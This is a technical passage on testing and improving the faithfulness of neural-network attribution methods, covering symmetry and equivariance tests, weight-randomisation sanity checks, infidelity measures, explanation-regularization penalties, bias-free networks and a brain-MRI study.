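The symmetry axiom is the special case in which the swap leaves the input unchanged. If $x_1 = x_2$, then $gx = x$, and equivariance implies that the two scores are equal. The axiom's condition that the two features have equal baseline values means that the baseline is invariant under the swap.

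The last column of the table counts against treating equivariance as faithfulness. The scores that pass the test are off by 1 every time, while those that fail are off by at most 0.5 and are exactly right at $(1, 2)$.

If the baseline is invariant, a failure still proves that there is some error. Resetting a feature then has the same effect before and after the transformation, so the earlier argument about equivalent networks applies. As in that argument, passing the test doesn't limit how large the error can be.

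### Which methods fail

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested a dozen explanation methods on several kinds of data:

| Data | Transformations | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | Shifts in time | Convolutional |
| Molecules, as graphs | Reordering the atoms | Graph network |
| 3D objects, as clouds of points | Reordering the points | Deep Set |
| Film reviews | Reordering the words | Bag of words |
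| Pictures of clothes | Horizontal and vertical shifts | Convolutional |
| Photographs (two datasets) | Rotations and reflections | WideResNet |

The shifts wrap around, so whatever leaves at one edge returns at the other. Some groups had far more than $10^{32}$ members, and for those the researchers averaged over 50 random transformations. All the networks except the WideResNets were exactly invariant, so any score below 1 on the other networks' data showed a problem with the explanation.

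Two attribution methods, Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation, consistently failed. Both rely on random baselines, which a shift or a reordering generally changes. In one example, a network gave a picture of a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after a shift, but the Gradient Shap heatmap looked clearly different. More random draws would remove the part of this failure due to chance, but they would remove the whole failure only if the distribution the baselines come from is invariant.

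Methods that use the network's loss to find influential training examples always passed, because applying a symmetry to the input can't change an invariant network's loss. Methods that use the network's hidden activations, including those that detect concepts, passed only on layers whose activations were invariant.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that gradient-based attributions are equivariant if the baseline is invariant and the transformations only rearrange the features. The second condition is needed because other transformations can change the gradient in the opposite way to the input. For instance, doubling $x_1$ and halving $x_2$ leaves $x_1x_2$ unchanged. This takes the input from $(2, 1)$ to $(4, \tfrac12)$ but the gradient from $(1, 2)$ to $(\tfrac12, 4)$, so the gradient's first entry halves when the first feature doubles.

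The most surprising result came from WideResNets, whose design favours invariance under rotations and reflections but allows training to break it. During training, their predictions stayed almost invariant while their gradients lost their equivariance. Convolutional networks that had lost their built-in invariance to shifts showed the same pattern. They came close to learning it from randomly shifted training examples, but their attributions shifted much less consistently.

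Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that a method can be reliable on an invariant network and unreliable on a nearly invariant one. But a low score on a nearly invariant network doesn't show that the method is wrong. As the earlier example of a tiny, fast ripple showed, a function's gradient can change a lot while its output hardly changes. If the trained network's gradients don't move with the picture, a heatmap of them that doesn't move either is accurate, though it is a poor guide to how larger changes to the picture would affect the output.

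### Averaging over the group

When an explanation should be invariant and isn't, Crabbé and van der Schaar average it over all the transformations:

$$e_{\mathrm{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} e(gx)$$

Transforming the input only reorders the terms being averaged, so the average can't change. On the heartbeats and the pictures of clothes, the invariance of concept-based explanations rose steadily as the average included more shifts, and became perfect when it included all of them.

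Attributions need a different average. If a heatmap already moves correctly with the picture, averaging it over every possible shift spreads the credit evenly over all the pixels. One has to move each heatmap back before averaging:

$$e_{\mathrm{eq}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1}e(gx)$$

In the swap example with the baseline $(1, 0)$, the averaged scores are $(1.25, 0.75)$ at the input $(2, 1)$ and $(0.75, 1.25)$ at $(1, 2)$, so they are equivariant. But they are less accurate than the original scores. At $(2, 1)$, resetting the first feature to its baseline value lowers the output by 1, and resetting the second lowers it by 2. The original scores of $(0.5, 1.5)$ were each off by 0.5, whereas the averaged scores are off by 0.25 and 1.25 and wrongly rank the first feature above the second.

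The averaged scores equal the average of the attributions from the baselines $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so they no longer explain the output relative to $(1, 0)$ alone. Someone who has no reason to prefer either baseline may want this average. For someone who chose $(1, 0)$ deliberately, averaging only makes the scores look consistent. Averaging also does not change the network, unlike training that rewards a network for equivariant heatmaps.

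### Adding a constant to every input

An earlier test changes how the data represents a picture. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add a fixed list of numbers $m$ to every input and adjust the biases in the network's first layer to cancel it. If a unit computes $w \cdot x + b_1$, its new bias is $b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m$, so that

$$w \cdot (x + m) + b_2 = w \cdot x + b_1$$

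The original and adjusted networks give the same output for every picture when each receives it in its own encoding. The researchers require the heatmaps to match too, and call this requirement input invariance. It goes beyond implementation invariance because the two networks give different outputs when fed the same raw numbers.

They tried this on handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for both networks, but the gradient multiplied by the input did not. Integrated gradients failed when the baseline was all zeros and passed when it was a black image.

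Whether integrated gradients passes the test thus depends on the baseline, because an all-zero baseline compares the digit with a black page in the first encoding and a white page in the second. For the linear function $2x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(3, 4)$, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave $(6, 4)$. Subtracting 1 from both features turns the input into $(2, 3)$ and the function into $2x_1 + x_2 + 3$, and the scores become $(4, 3)$. These scores are also correct, because zero now represents an original value of 1, and resetting the features from 3 and 4 to 1 lowers the output by 4 and 3 respectively.

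Kindermans and colleagues also found shifts for which the black baseline failed. They added a picture of a checkered box, and then a hand-drawn cat adjusted so that multiplying the gradient by the input would reveal it. They limited the cat to 0.3 units of brightness so that the digit remained visible. Most of the attribution methods then showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. The exception was PatternAttribution, which takes its reference from how the pixels vary together, which a constant shift doesn't affect.

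The black baseline failed because the researchers defined it as a uniform image at the lowest brightness in the data. After a cat is added to every picture, a black picture is no longer uniform. If the baseline instead moves with the data, from $x'$ to $x' + m$, integrated gradients pass for every constant shift. The failure therefore reflects a careless rule for choosing the baseline more than a flaw in the formula. The practical worry remains because, as Kindermans and colleagues point out, a cat in a heatmap is easy to spot, but a similar distortion in audio or text might not be.

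### Explanations that ignore the network

The trivial explanation described earlier, which is constant by construction, passes all the tests in this section so far. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) similarly observe in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a constant explanation is the most stable, meaning it changes least when the input changes slightly.

Completeness rules that explanation out, but not this one:

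$$e_i(x) = \frac{F(x) - F(x')}{n}$$

Dividing the change in output equally among the $n$ features always produces a flat heatmap, yet it satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance. If the baseline is invariant, this method is also equivariant under every rearrangement that leaves the network's output unchanged. Of the requirements discussed so far, the dummy axiom most plainly excludes it.

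A useful explanation therefore also has to change when the network changes in a way that matters. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of this. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down to the input. The other shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. If the heatmaps look the same afterwards, they can't be showing what the original network learned.

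The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which had passed the constant-shift test, barely changed even when all the weights were random. It discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, and its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Adebayo and colleagues traced part of this resemblance to convolutional architecture. In a small network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are on, and this pattern changes at edges even when the weights are random.

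Whether integrated gradients passed the test depended on whether one kept the signs of the scores. After the researchers had randomised many layers, a bird was still recognisable in the heatmap, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. This is because the method multiplies by the input, and a picture multiplied by random numbers still looks like the picture. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, credit the point about signs to a reply by Sundararajan and Taly.

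### Problems with random weights

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result of the sanity check depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network should rely on it, and a random network may well respond to it too. Similar heatmaps would then be correct for both networks.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the right heatmap for a trained network would differ from the one for a random network. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to a particular set of five classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network and only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed the test on digits with added shapes, where its heatmap highlighted whichever object the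 network had learned to classify. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate the common methods.

Binder and colleagues found that the weight-randomization test ranked methods differently from a test of faithfulness. For the faithfulness test, they replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured the fall in the network's predicted probability. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, but worse on the randomization test. This shows that how much a heatmap changes when the weights are randomized is a poor measure of its faithfulness. It doesn't vindicate guided backpropagation, which gave heavy credit to an idle patch in the experiments by Khakzar and colleagues.

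Binder and colleagues give several reasons:

- Noise scores very well. A common measure of similarity between heatmaps depends on how their pixels vary together, and this is zero on average for unrelated noise. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.
- Randomising from the output down leaves the early layers intact. If those layers ignore a feature, it remains a dummy whatever happens above them, and a faithful method should keep giving it zero.
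- Large activations tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit receives two equally large groups of activations, one at least ten times as strong as the other, through random weights. If the strong group's contribution is positive, their theorem puts the chance that the weak group matches it at about 3% or less.
- Some networks carry activations past a layer through skip connections. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the output scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation shouldn't have changed much either.

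They recommend using the test only to ask whether random weights have any effect on the explanation.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair it. Their Smooth version averages the heatmaps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them. This made the gradient-based methods look worse, as one would expect if noise had been helping them. Their Efficient version randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes:

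$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original heatmap, $\hat e$ is the one after randomisation, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is high when they are spread over many values. The Efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 order. But a histogram doesn't record where the scores are, so $q$ would be zero even if randomisation moved all the same scores to different pixels.

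All the methods Hedström and colleagues tested changed somewhat, so all passed the yes-or-no test. The researchers also checked the reliability of the tests by seeing whether small disturbances left the results unchanged and large ones altered them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test and the two new versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The new versions usually did better, though often only slightly.

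No replacement has become standard. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) still reinitialises ten random layers and treats a larger change in the heatmap as evidence of greater dependence on the weights, despite the problem with noise. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a supplementary check. Randomising the last three layers left the ranking of pixels in heatmaps from one variant of LRP almost unchanged. Those layers turn the network's visual features into a choice of label, so these heatmaps can explain little about why the network chose one label over another.

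The choice of similarity measure can also reverse a test's result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a network's built-in heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its original version after full randomisation, which suggests a clear failure. But only 10.9% of the patches originally in the top tenth were still there, about what one would expect by chance. Smooth heatmaps with no negative scores have high cosine similarity whatever they highlight. For example, two 100-pixel maps that assign 1.5 to ten pixels and 1 to the rest have a cosine similarity of 0.98 even if their highlighted pixels don't overlap. Crabbé and van der Schaar's scores also use cosine similarity, so a high equivariance score for such a map is weak evidence.

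Sarpong and Commey describe tests with random weights and labels as necessary but not sufficient for calling something an explanation. Passing the symmetry tests as well is still not sufficient. Suppose a method scores each pixel by looking up its brightness in a table of random numbers, generated with the network's weights as the seed. The heatmap moves with the picture and changes completely when the weights change, but it contains no information about how the network uses any pixel.

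### Stability and infidelity

To rule out such a heatmap, one has to compare the scores with what the network does. Yeh and colleagues define infidelity as the average squared error in predicting the effects of a chosen set of changes:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(e, F, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot e(x) - (F(x) - F(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is the change that one subtracts from the input, drawn at random from the chosen set, and the scores are per unit of change in each feature. Their measure of instability, called max-sensitivity, doesn't involve the network's output at all. It is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most $r$:

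$$\mathrm{SENS}(e, F, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|e(y) - e(x)\|$$

The earlier example of $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ shows the difference. Resetting either feature to zero, or both, lowers the output by 1. If the three resets are equally likely, these are the errors:

| Scores | Infidelity |
|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 1 |
| $(1, 1)$, the gradient | 1/3 |
| $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, integrated gradients | 1/6 |
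| $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23)$, the best possible | 1/9 |

All four pairs treat the features equally. Constant scores of $(0, 0)$ have the best possible max-sensitivity, zero, but the worst infidelity in the table.

The best scores depend on which changes to the input one includes. Yeh and colleagues prove that for very small changes to one feature at a time, the best scores are the gradient. If each change removes one feature, the best scores multiplied by the input give the effect of each removal. With a particular weighting of all subsets of features, the same product gives the Shapley value. If the only change is to reset every feature to the baseline, any explanation that satisfies completeness is optimal.

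Stability and fidelity can improve together. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over inputs close to the one of interest, and in most of their experiments this lowered both max-sensitivity and infidelity. The gradient at a single point can reflect a small local variation that has little to do with how the function responds to larger changes in the input, and averaging smooths out that variation. But the smoothing has to be limited, because averaging over an ever wider area eventually produces the constant explanation.

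How stable an explanation should be depends on the network. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note that explanations can change faster than the function they describe, which is a reason to smooth them. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) argue for requiring stable scores only where the network itself is stable. Where a small change to the input flips the output, a faithful explanation may have to change sharply too.

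Some recent measures of consistency go beyond this limit. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes the cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of different sentences with the same label, such as two positive film reviews, and treats a high average as a sign of consistent reasoning. But having the same label isn't a symmetry of the network. One review may be positive because of its first word and another because of its last, and a network that reads both correctly should get different scores for them. The paper does measure fidelity separately, by masking the five highest-scoring words and recording the fall in the network's confidence.

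## How a requirement becomes a training constraint

When a network's attributions break a requirement, one can correct the attribution scores, add a penalty on them to the training objective, or choose an architecture in which the requirement always holds. Only the last two can change how the network responds to its inputs, and a penalty doesn't always change the network as intended.

A model receives readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ from two thermometers and has to output the temperature. Both thermometers work throughout training, so every record has $x_1 = x_2 = t$, and the right output is $t$. Model A, the copied-column model from earlier, outputs $x_1$ and ignores the second thermometer. At $t = 1$, with a zero baseline, its scores are $(1, 0)$. An engineer may not want the output to depend so heavily on one instrument, which could fail or be attacked. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) raises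 the same concern about sensors. Suppose the engineer asks for equal scores, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

The symmetry axiom doesn't require this, because model A isn't symmetric. It outputs 1 for the readings $(1, 0)$ and 0 for $(0, 1)$. Its uneven scores are already correct. The engineer wants a different model, such as model B, which outputs the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$.

### Correcting the scores

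The quickest way to credit the two thermometers equally is to average A's scores with their swapped version, as in the group averages described earlier. The scores become $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, but A's output still doesn't depend on the second thermometer. If the first one fails and reads 0, the output falls by 1, although the new scores imply a fall of only $\tfrac12$.

Correcting scores can also make them more accurate. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains a second network to predict Shapley values quickly. Its raw predictions $\hat\phi_i$ may not add up to the change in output, so a final step divides the shortfall equally among the $n$ features:

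$$\hat\phi_i \;\longrightarrow\; \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{n}\Big(F(x) - F(x') - \sum_j \hat\phi_j\Big)$$

This step moves the scores to the nearest list that satisfies completeness. The true Shapley values also satisfy it, so by Pythagoras's theorem the step cannot move the estimates further from them. Suppose the estimates for model A are $(0.7, 0.1)$. They sum to 0.8 instead of 1, so the step adds 0.1 to each, giving $(0.8, 0.2)$. The distance from the true values $(1, 0)$ drops from 0.32 to 0.28. The guarantee covers only the list as a whole, so an individual score can get worse, as the second thermometer's does here by doubling when it should be zero.

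Averaging A's scores is also a projection, since $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ is the pair of equal scores nearest to $(1, 0)$. Averaging does harm here because A's correct scores are unequal. Forcing scores to meet a requirement is safe in this sense only when the correct scores also meet it.

*Show or Suppress?* (2021) penalises explanations for giving credit to imprecisely measured inputs. It applies this penalty to the explainer, which makes the explanation play down those inputs without changing the model. It also applies the penalty to the predictor, so that training pushes the model itself towards explanations that rely on them less.

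### A penalty in the training objective

Training normally adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to reduce a task loss $\mathcal L$, which measures its errors on the training data. Explanation regularization adds a second term:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{(x,y)\in X}\Big[\mathcal L(F_\theta; x, y) + \lambda\,\Omega\big(A(F_\theta, x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $X$ is the training data, $y$ is the right answer for input $x$, $A$ gives the attributions, $\Omega$ turns them into a single penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. For the thermometers, a suitable penalty is $\Omega = (A_1 - A_2)^2$. At $t = 1$, this penalty is 1 for model A and 0 for model B.

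Many versions of $\Omega$ compare the scores with a target. In *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025), a language model's integrated gradients should match a list of word scores prepared in advance, and $\Omega$ is the mean squared difference. Other penalties specify only how scores should relate to each other. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, penalise differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels. For gene data they use

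$$\Omega = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2$$

where $W_{ij}$ says how closely genes $i$ and $j$ are related, and $\bar\phi_i$ is the average size of gene $i$'s score across the data. This asks for something weaker than even credit in each explanation. If a model relied only on the first of two related genes for half the patients and only on the second for the other half, the averages could be equal and the penalty zero.

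To train on such a penalty, one has to differentiate it with respect to the weights. But gradient-based scores already contain a derivative with respect to the inputs, so training needs a derivative of a derivative:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\left(\frac{\partial F_\theta(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

Software computes this with a second backward pass through the network, called double backpropagation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows what it does in a ReLU network. A single unit illustrates the pattern. If $F = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx + c)$, the input gradient is $ab$ where the unit is on and 0 where it is off. Where the unit is on, the penalty $(ab)^2$ has derivatives $2ab^2$ and $2a^2b$ with respect to the weights $a$ and $b$, but zero with respect to the bias $c$. The penalty therefore flattens slopes at the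 training points by changing the weights, and only the task loss adjusts the bias.

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) points out that the explainer also has to be differentiable and use little time and memory, because training calls it at every step. Simple gradients are popular for this reason, whereas integrated gradients need many evaluations per input. Erion and colleagues reduce the computation with expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. For each training example, they sample as few as one baseline and one point on the line between that baseline and the input, and rely on the errors averaging out over many steps.

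The choice of output matters as well. Some penalties use the gradient of the task loss instead of the gradient of the model's output. With a squared-error loss, this is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\,\tfrac12\big(F(x) - y\big)^2 = \big(F(x) - y\big)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Fel and colleagues note that the loss gradient is zero whenever the model fits the data exactly. Model A does, so it would incur no penalty on loss gradients, even though it ignores one thermometer completely.

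How the scores are added up also matters. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) attribute the change in loss between an input and a slightly altered copy, and penalise the size of the attributions. If size is measured by the plain sum, the penalty equals the change in loss, by completeness, and contributions of $+1$ and $-1$ cancel to 0. Summing their absolute values gives 2 instead.

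If the model is linear, $F = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the penalty does what the engineer wants. Fitting the data requires $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, and equal scores require $w_1 = w_2$, so only model B satisfies both. Fel and colleagues prove a related result. They discourage a model's output from depending on a direction $v$ in its activations $z$, such as one that distinguishes water from land backgrounds in bird pictures. If the output is $w \cdot z + b$, the penalties from seven attribution methods all have the form $c\,(w \cdot v)^2$ and differ only in the constant $c$. If the task has a best solution that doesn't use $v$, all seven penalties select the same solutions.

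The proof assumes that the data vary along $v$. The thermometer data don't vary along $x_1 - x_2$, so $c$ would be zero for integrated gradients in that direction, and the penalty would accept any linear model. Using the plain gradient, which has $c = 1$, avoids this problem, and so does scoring the two readings separately.

### Building the requirement into the architecture

An architecture can rule out model A from the start. If the network receives only the sum of the readings, it computes $h(x_1 + x_2)$ for some function $h$. Fitting the data then requires $h(2t) = t$, so the network matches model B as long as the average reading stays within the range covered in training.

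A more flexible symmetric architecture could also learn $(x_1 + x_2)/2 + (x_1 - x_2)^2/2$, which fits the data just as well. The architecture guarantees that the two thermometers matter equally. At $t = 1$, setting either reading alone to zero leaves the output at 1, but integrated gradients from zero still give each a score of one half.

Architecture can also make a good attribution method cheap enough to use in training. In most networks, each unit adds a constant, called a bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, remove all these constants. ReLU units, and pooling layers that take an average or a maximum, then scale with their inputs, so the whole network satisfies

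$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x) \quad \text{for all } \alpha \ge 0$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ shows that the gradient at $\alpha x$ equals the gradient at $x$. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, and the integral in integrated gradients becomes trivial:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha x)}{\partial (\alpha x_i)}\,d\alpha = x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

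In these networks, input times gradient equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline, so it satisfies the same axioms while requiring only one gradient evaluation. On ordinary networks it fails sensitivity(a), as the flattening example showed. That network needs a bias to bend at 1. Without biases, a ReLU network with one input can bend only at zero, so its output can't rise and then level off as it does in the example.

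Hesse and colleagues trained each of three image classifiers with and without bias terms on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels. The last two columns give the average relative difference between input times gradient and integrated gradients.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference, with biases | Difference, without |
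|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain come from approximating the integral. Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is fair for VGG16, but ResNet-50's error rate rises by about a fifth, from 7.44% to 8.88%. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) reports a larger loss on a stricter measure, which counts only the network's first choice. ResNet-50 scored 76.12%, compared with 75.81% without batch normalisation and 73.51% without batch normalisation or biases.

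Input times gradient in a bias-free network takes much less computation than expected gradients. Expected gradients needed about 32 samples per input to work as well, and with that many samples, training ResNet-50 took about 130 times as long. Bias-free networks also have an exact symmetry. Multiplying an image by a positive constant changes its contrast and multiplies every logit by the same constant, so the ranking of the labels stays the same.

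But the design fixes the baseline at zero and forces the output there to be zero. Features with values near zero tend to get low scores, which may be misleading if zero doesn't mean "absent". A network may also learn a substitute for the missing constants. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that bias-free networks of another design can learn implicit biases from features present in every picture, such as its edges.

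The evidence on whether removing biases improves explanations is mixed. The 2024 benchmark used networks that had already trained on pictures with missing patches. It deleted one patch of a picture at a time and compared each patch's score with the effect of deleting it. On this test, removing batch normalisation improved every attribution method examined, and removing the biases too improved almost all of them further. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) found that removing biases allowed a complete decomposition of the output but did not improve the best visual explanations of ResNet-50. The studies measured different things, and only the deletion test assessed faithfulness directly.

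### What the penalty leaves open

A flexible network can also satisfy the engineer's penalty without becoming model B. Let $d = x_1 - x_2$ be the difference between the readings, and let model C be

$$C(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \frac{d}{2}\,w(d)$$

where $w$ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at $d = 0$ and falls to 0 once the readings differ by more than, say, 0.1. When the thermometers agree, C outputs $t$ like the other two models. When they clearly disagree, the second term vanishes and C outputs $x_1$, like model A. Close to agreement it behaves like the average, so its gradient at any training record is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

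The table compares the three models at $t = 1$. "Cost" means the fall in output when a reading drops to 0. The last two columns use the baseline $(0, 0)$.

| Model | Gradient | Cost of setting $x_1$ to 0 | Cost of setting $x_2$ to 0 | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| B | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | ½ | ½ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ |
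| C | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | 1 | 0 | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $(1, 0)$ |

B's even credit is faithful, because losing either thermometer removes exactly the half that its score implies. C's scores are just as even but unfaithful, because C is as badly wrong as A if the first thermometer fails.

The example also shows that the definition of cosmetic consistency, with its test of "no gain in faithfulness", needs some care. A's original scores predict the effects of both resets perfectly, so training could not improve on them, and read literally the definition would count B as cosmetic too. Comparing the change in the scores with the change in the effects of interventions is more useful. From A to B, the scores and the effects of the resets both change from $(1, 0)$ to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. From A to C, only the scores change, as also happens when someone averages A's scores after training.

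The verdict also depends on the intervention. C's gradient correctly predicts the effect of a very small error in either reading. C would meet the needs of an engineer who worried only about such errors, but not of one who worried about a dead thermometer.

Integrated gradients gives B and C the same scores because the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ passes only through inputs where the readings agree ($x_1 = x_2$), and there the two models have identical gradients. Expected gradients with baselines from the data has the same problem, since the readings also agree along every line between two training records. The Shapley values differ between the models because they depend on the outputs at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $(1, 0)$ would also distinguish the models, giving the second thermometer a score of ½ in B and 0 in C.

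However, penalising uneven Shapley values only moves the gap elsewhere. Consider a model D:

$$D(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \frac{d}{2}\,w(x_1x_2)$$

If either reading is 0, the bump equals 1 and D outputs the average, so the two thermometers get equal Shapley values. But if the second thermometer reads ½ instead of 1, D's output doesn't change, while the same error in the first thermometer lowers the output by ½. Integrated gradients would detect this unequal dependence, giving the first thermometer a score of at least 0.84. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) proposes using penalties based on several explainers at once, which here would exclude both C and D. However, a penalty constrains the model only at the inputs where an explainer evaluates it.

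The thermometer data determine how the output changes when both readings rise together, but not when they move apart. Networks with many features have the same gap. Natural photographs, for example, vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, warn that a network can satisfy a constraint on its gradients by changing them only in directions that lead away from the natural data, which leaves its predictions on that data unchanged. They therefore add a penalty that keeps gradients close to directions in which the data vary. The penalty wouldn't exclude C, whose gradient $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ already points along the data.

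Smoothness helps more. Suppose the slope with respect to $x_2$ can change by at most $M$ per unit of $x_2$. If that slope is ½ at $(1, 1)$, the cost of setting $x_2$ to 0 must lie within $M/2$ of ½:

$$\left|\big(F(1,1) - F(1,0)\big) - \tfrac12\right| \le \int_0^1 M(1 - s)\,ds = \frac{M}{2}$$

With $M = 0.2$, the cost is between 0.4 and 0.6, so even credit is roughly right. This limit doesn't apply to C because C has a sharp bend, where its slope falls from ½ to 0 while the readings move only 0.1 apart. That requires an $M$ of at least 5. Removing the biases doesn't prevent such bends. If the bump depends on $d/(x_1 + x_2)$ instead of $d$, C scales with its input like any bias-free network and keeps the same scores and costs at $t = 1$.

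Trained networks can have this kind of gap too. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on two-feature data while penalising its gradient with respect to a feature it was supposed to ignore. The gradient was almost zero at every training point, but the boundary between the classes curved elsewhere, so the feature still affected the output. A strong penalty on weight size, which makes a network smoother, largely removed the curve.

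For the thermometers, models B and C both have zero task loss and zero attribution penalty, so increasing $\lambda$ can't steer training towards B. The architecture, starting weights, optimiser and any pressure towards smoothness can, but we can't tell from the objective alone which model they will lead to. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) therefore treats whether optimising explanations changes how a model makes its decisions as an empirical question.

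## What training for consistent explanations has achieved

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify brain tumours from MRI scans, with and without a penalty for inconsistent heatmaps. They measured the faithfulness of the heatmaps separately.

The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM. For each scan $x_i$, the penalty compares two of them. One is the heatmap of the original scan, $g(x_i)$, cropped and perhaps flipped by a random transformation $T_i$. The other is the heatmap of the scan after the same transformation. The two should match each other better than they match the heatmaps of other scans:

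$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp\big(s[T_i\,g(x_i),\; g(T_i x_i)]/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s[T_i\,g(x_i),\; g(T_j x_j)]/\tau\big)}$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The numerator rewards equivariance, and the denominator rules out the trivial solution of a constant heatmap, which would match every scan equally well and so do no better than chance.

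The data were 3,064 images from 233 patients, each with one of three tumour types. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but training didn't use the outlines. Akter and colleagues trained each version of the network five times, holding out a different group of patients each time.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game: the top-scoring pixel is inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
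| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last three rows show results from tests of faithfulness. Insertion restores pixels to a baseline image in order of their scores and averages the probability of the predicted class as the pixels are restored. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, and region removal does the same with whole patches. The heatmaps moved towards the tumours, but faithfulness improved on one test, worsened on another and stayed the same on the third.

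Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, so the gap between them is 0.37 for both networks. The penalty may have made the network more confident about partly hidden scans in general, which would raise both numbers whatever the heatmaps looked like. The changes are also smaller than the standard deviation across the five runs, which was 0.06 to 0.07.

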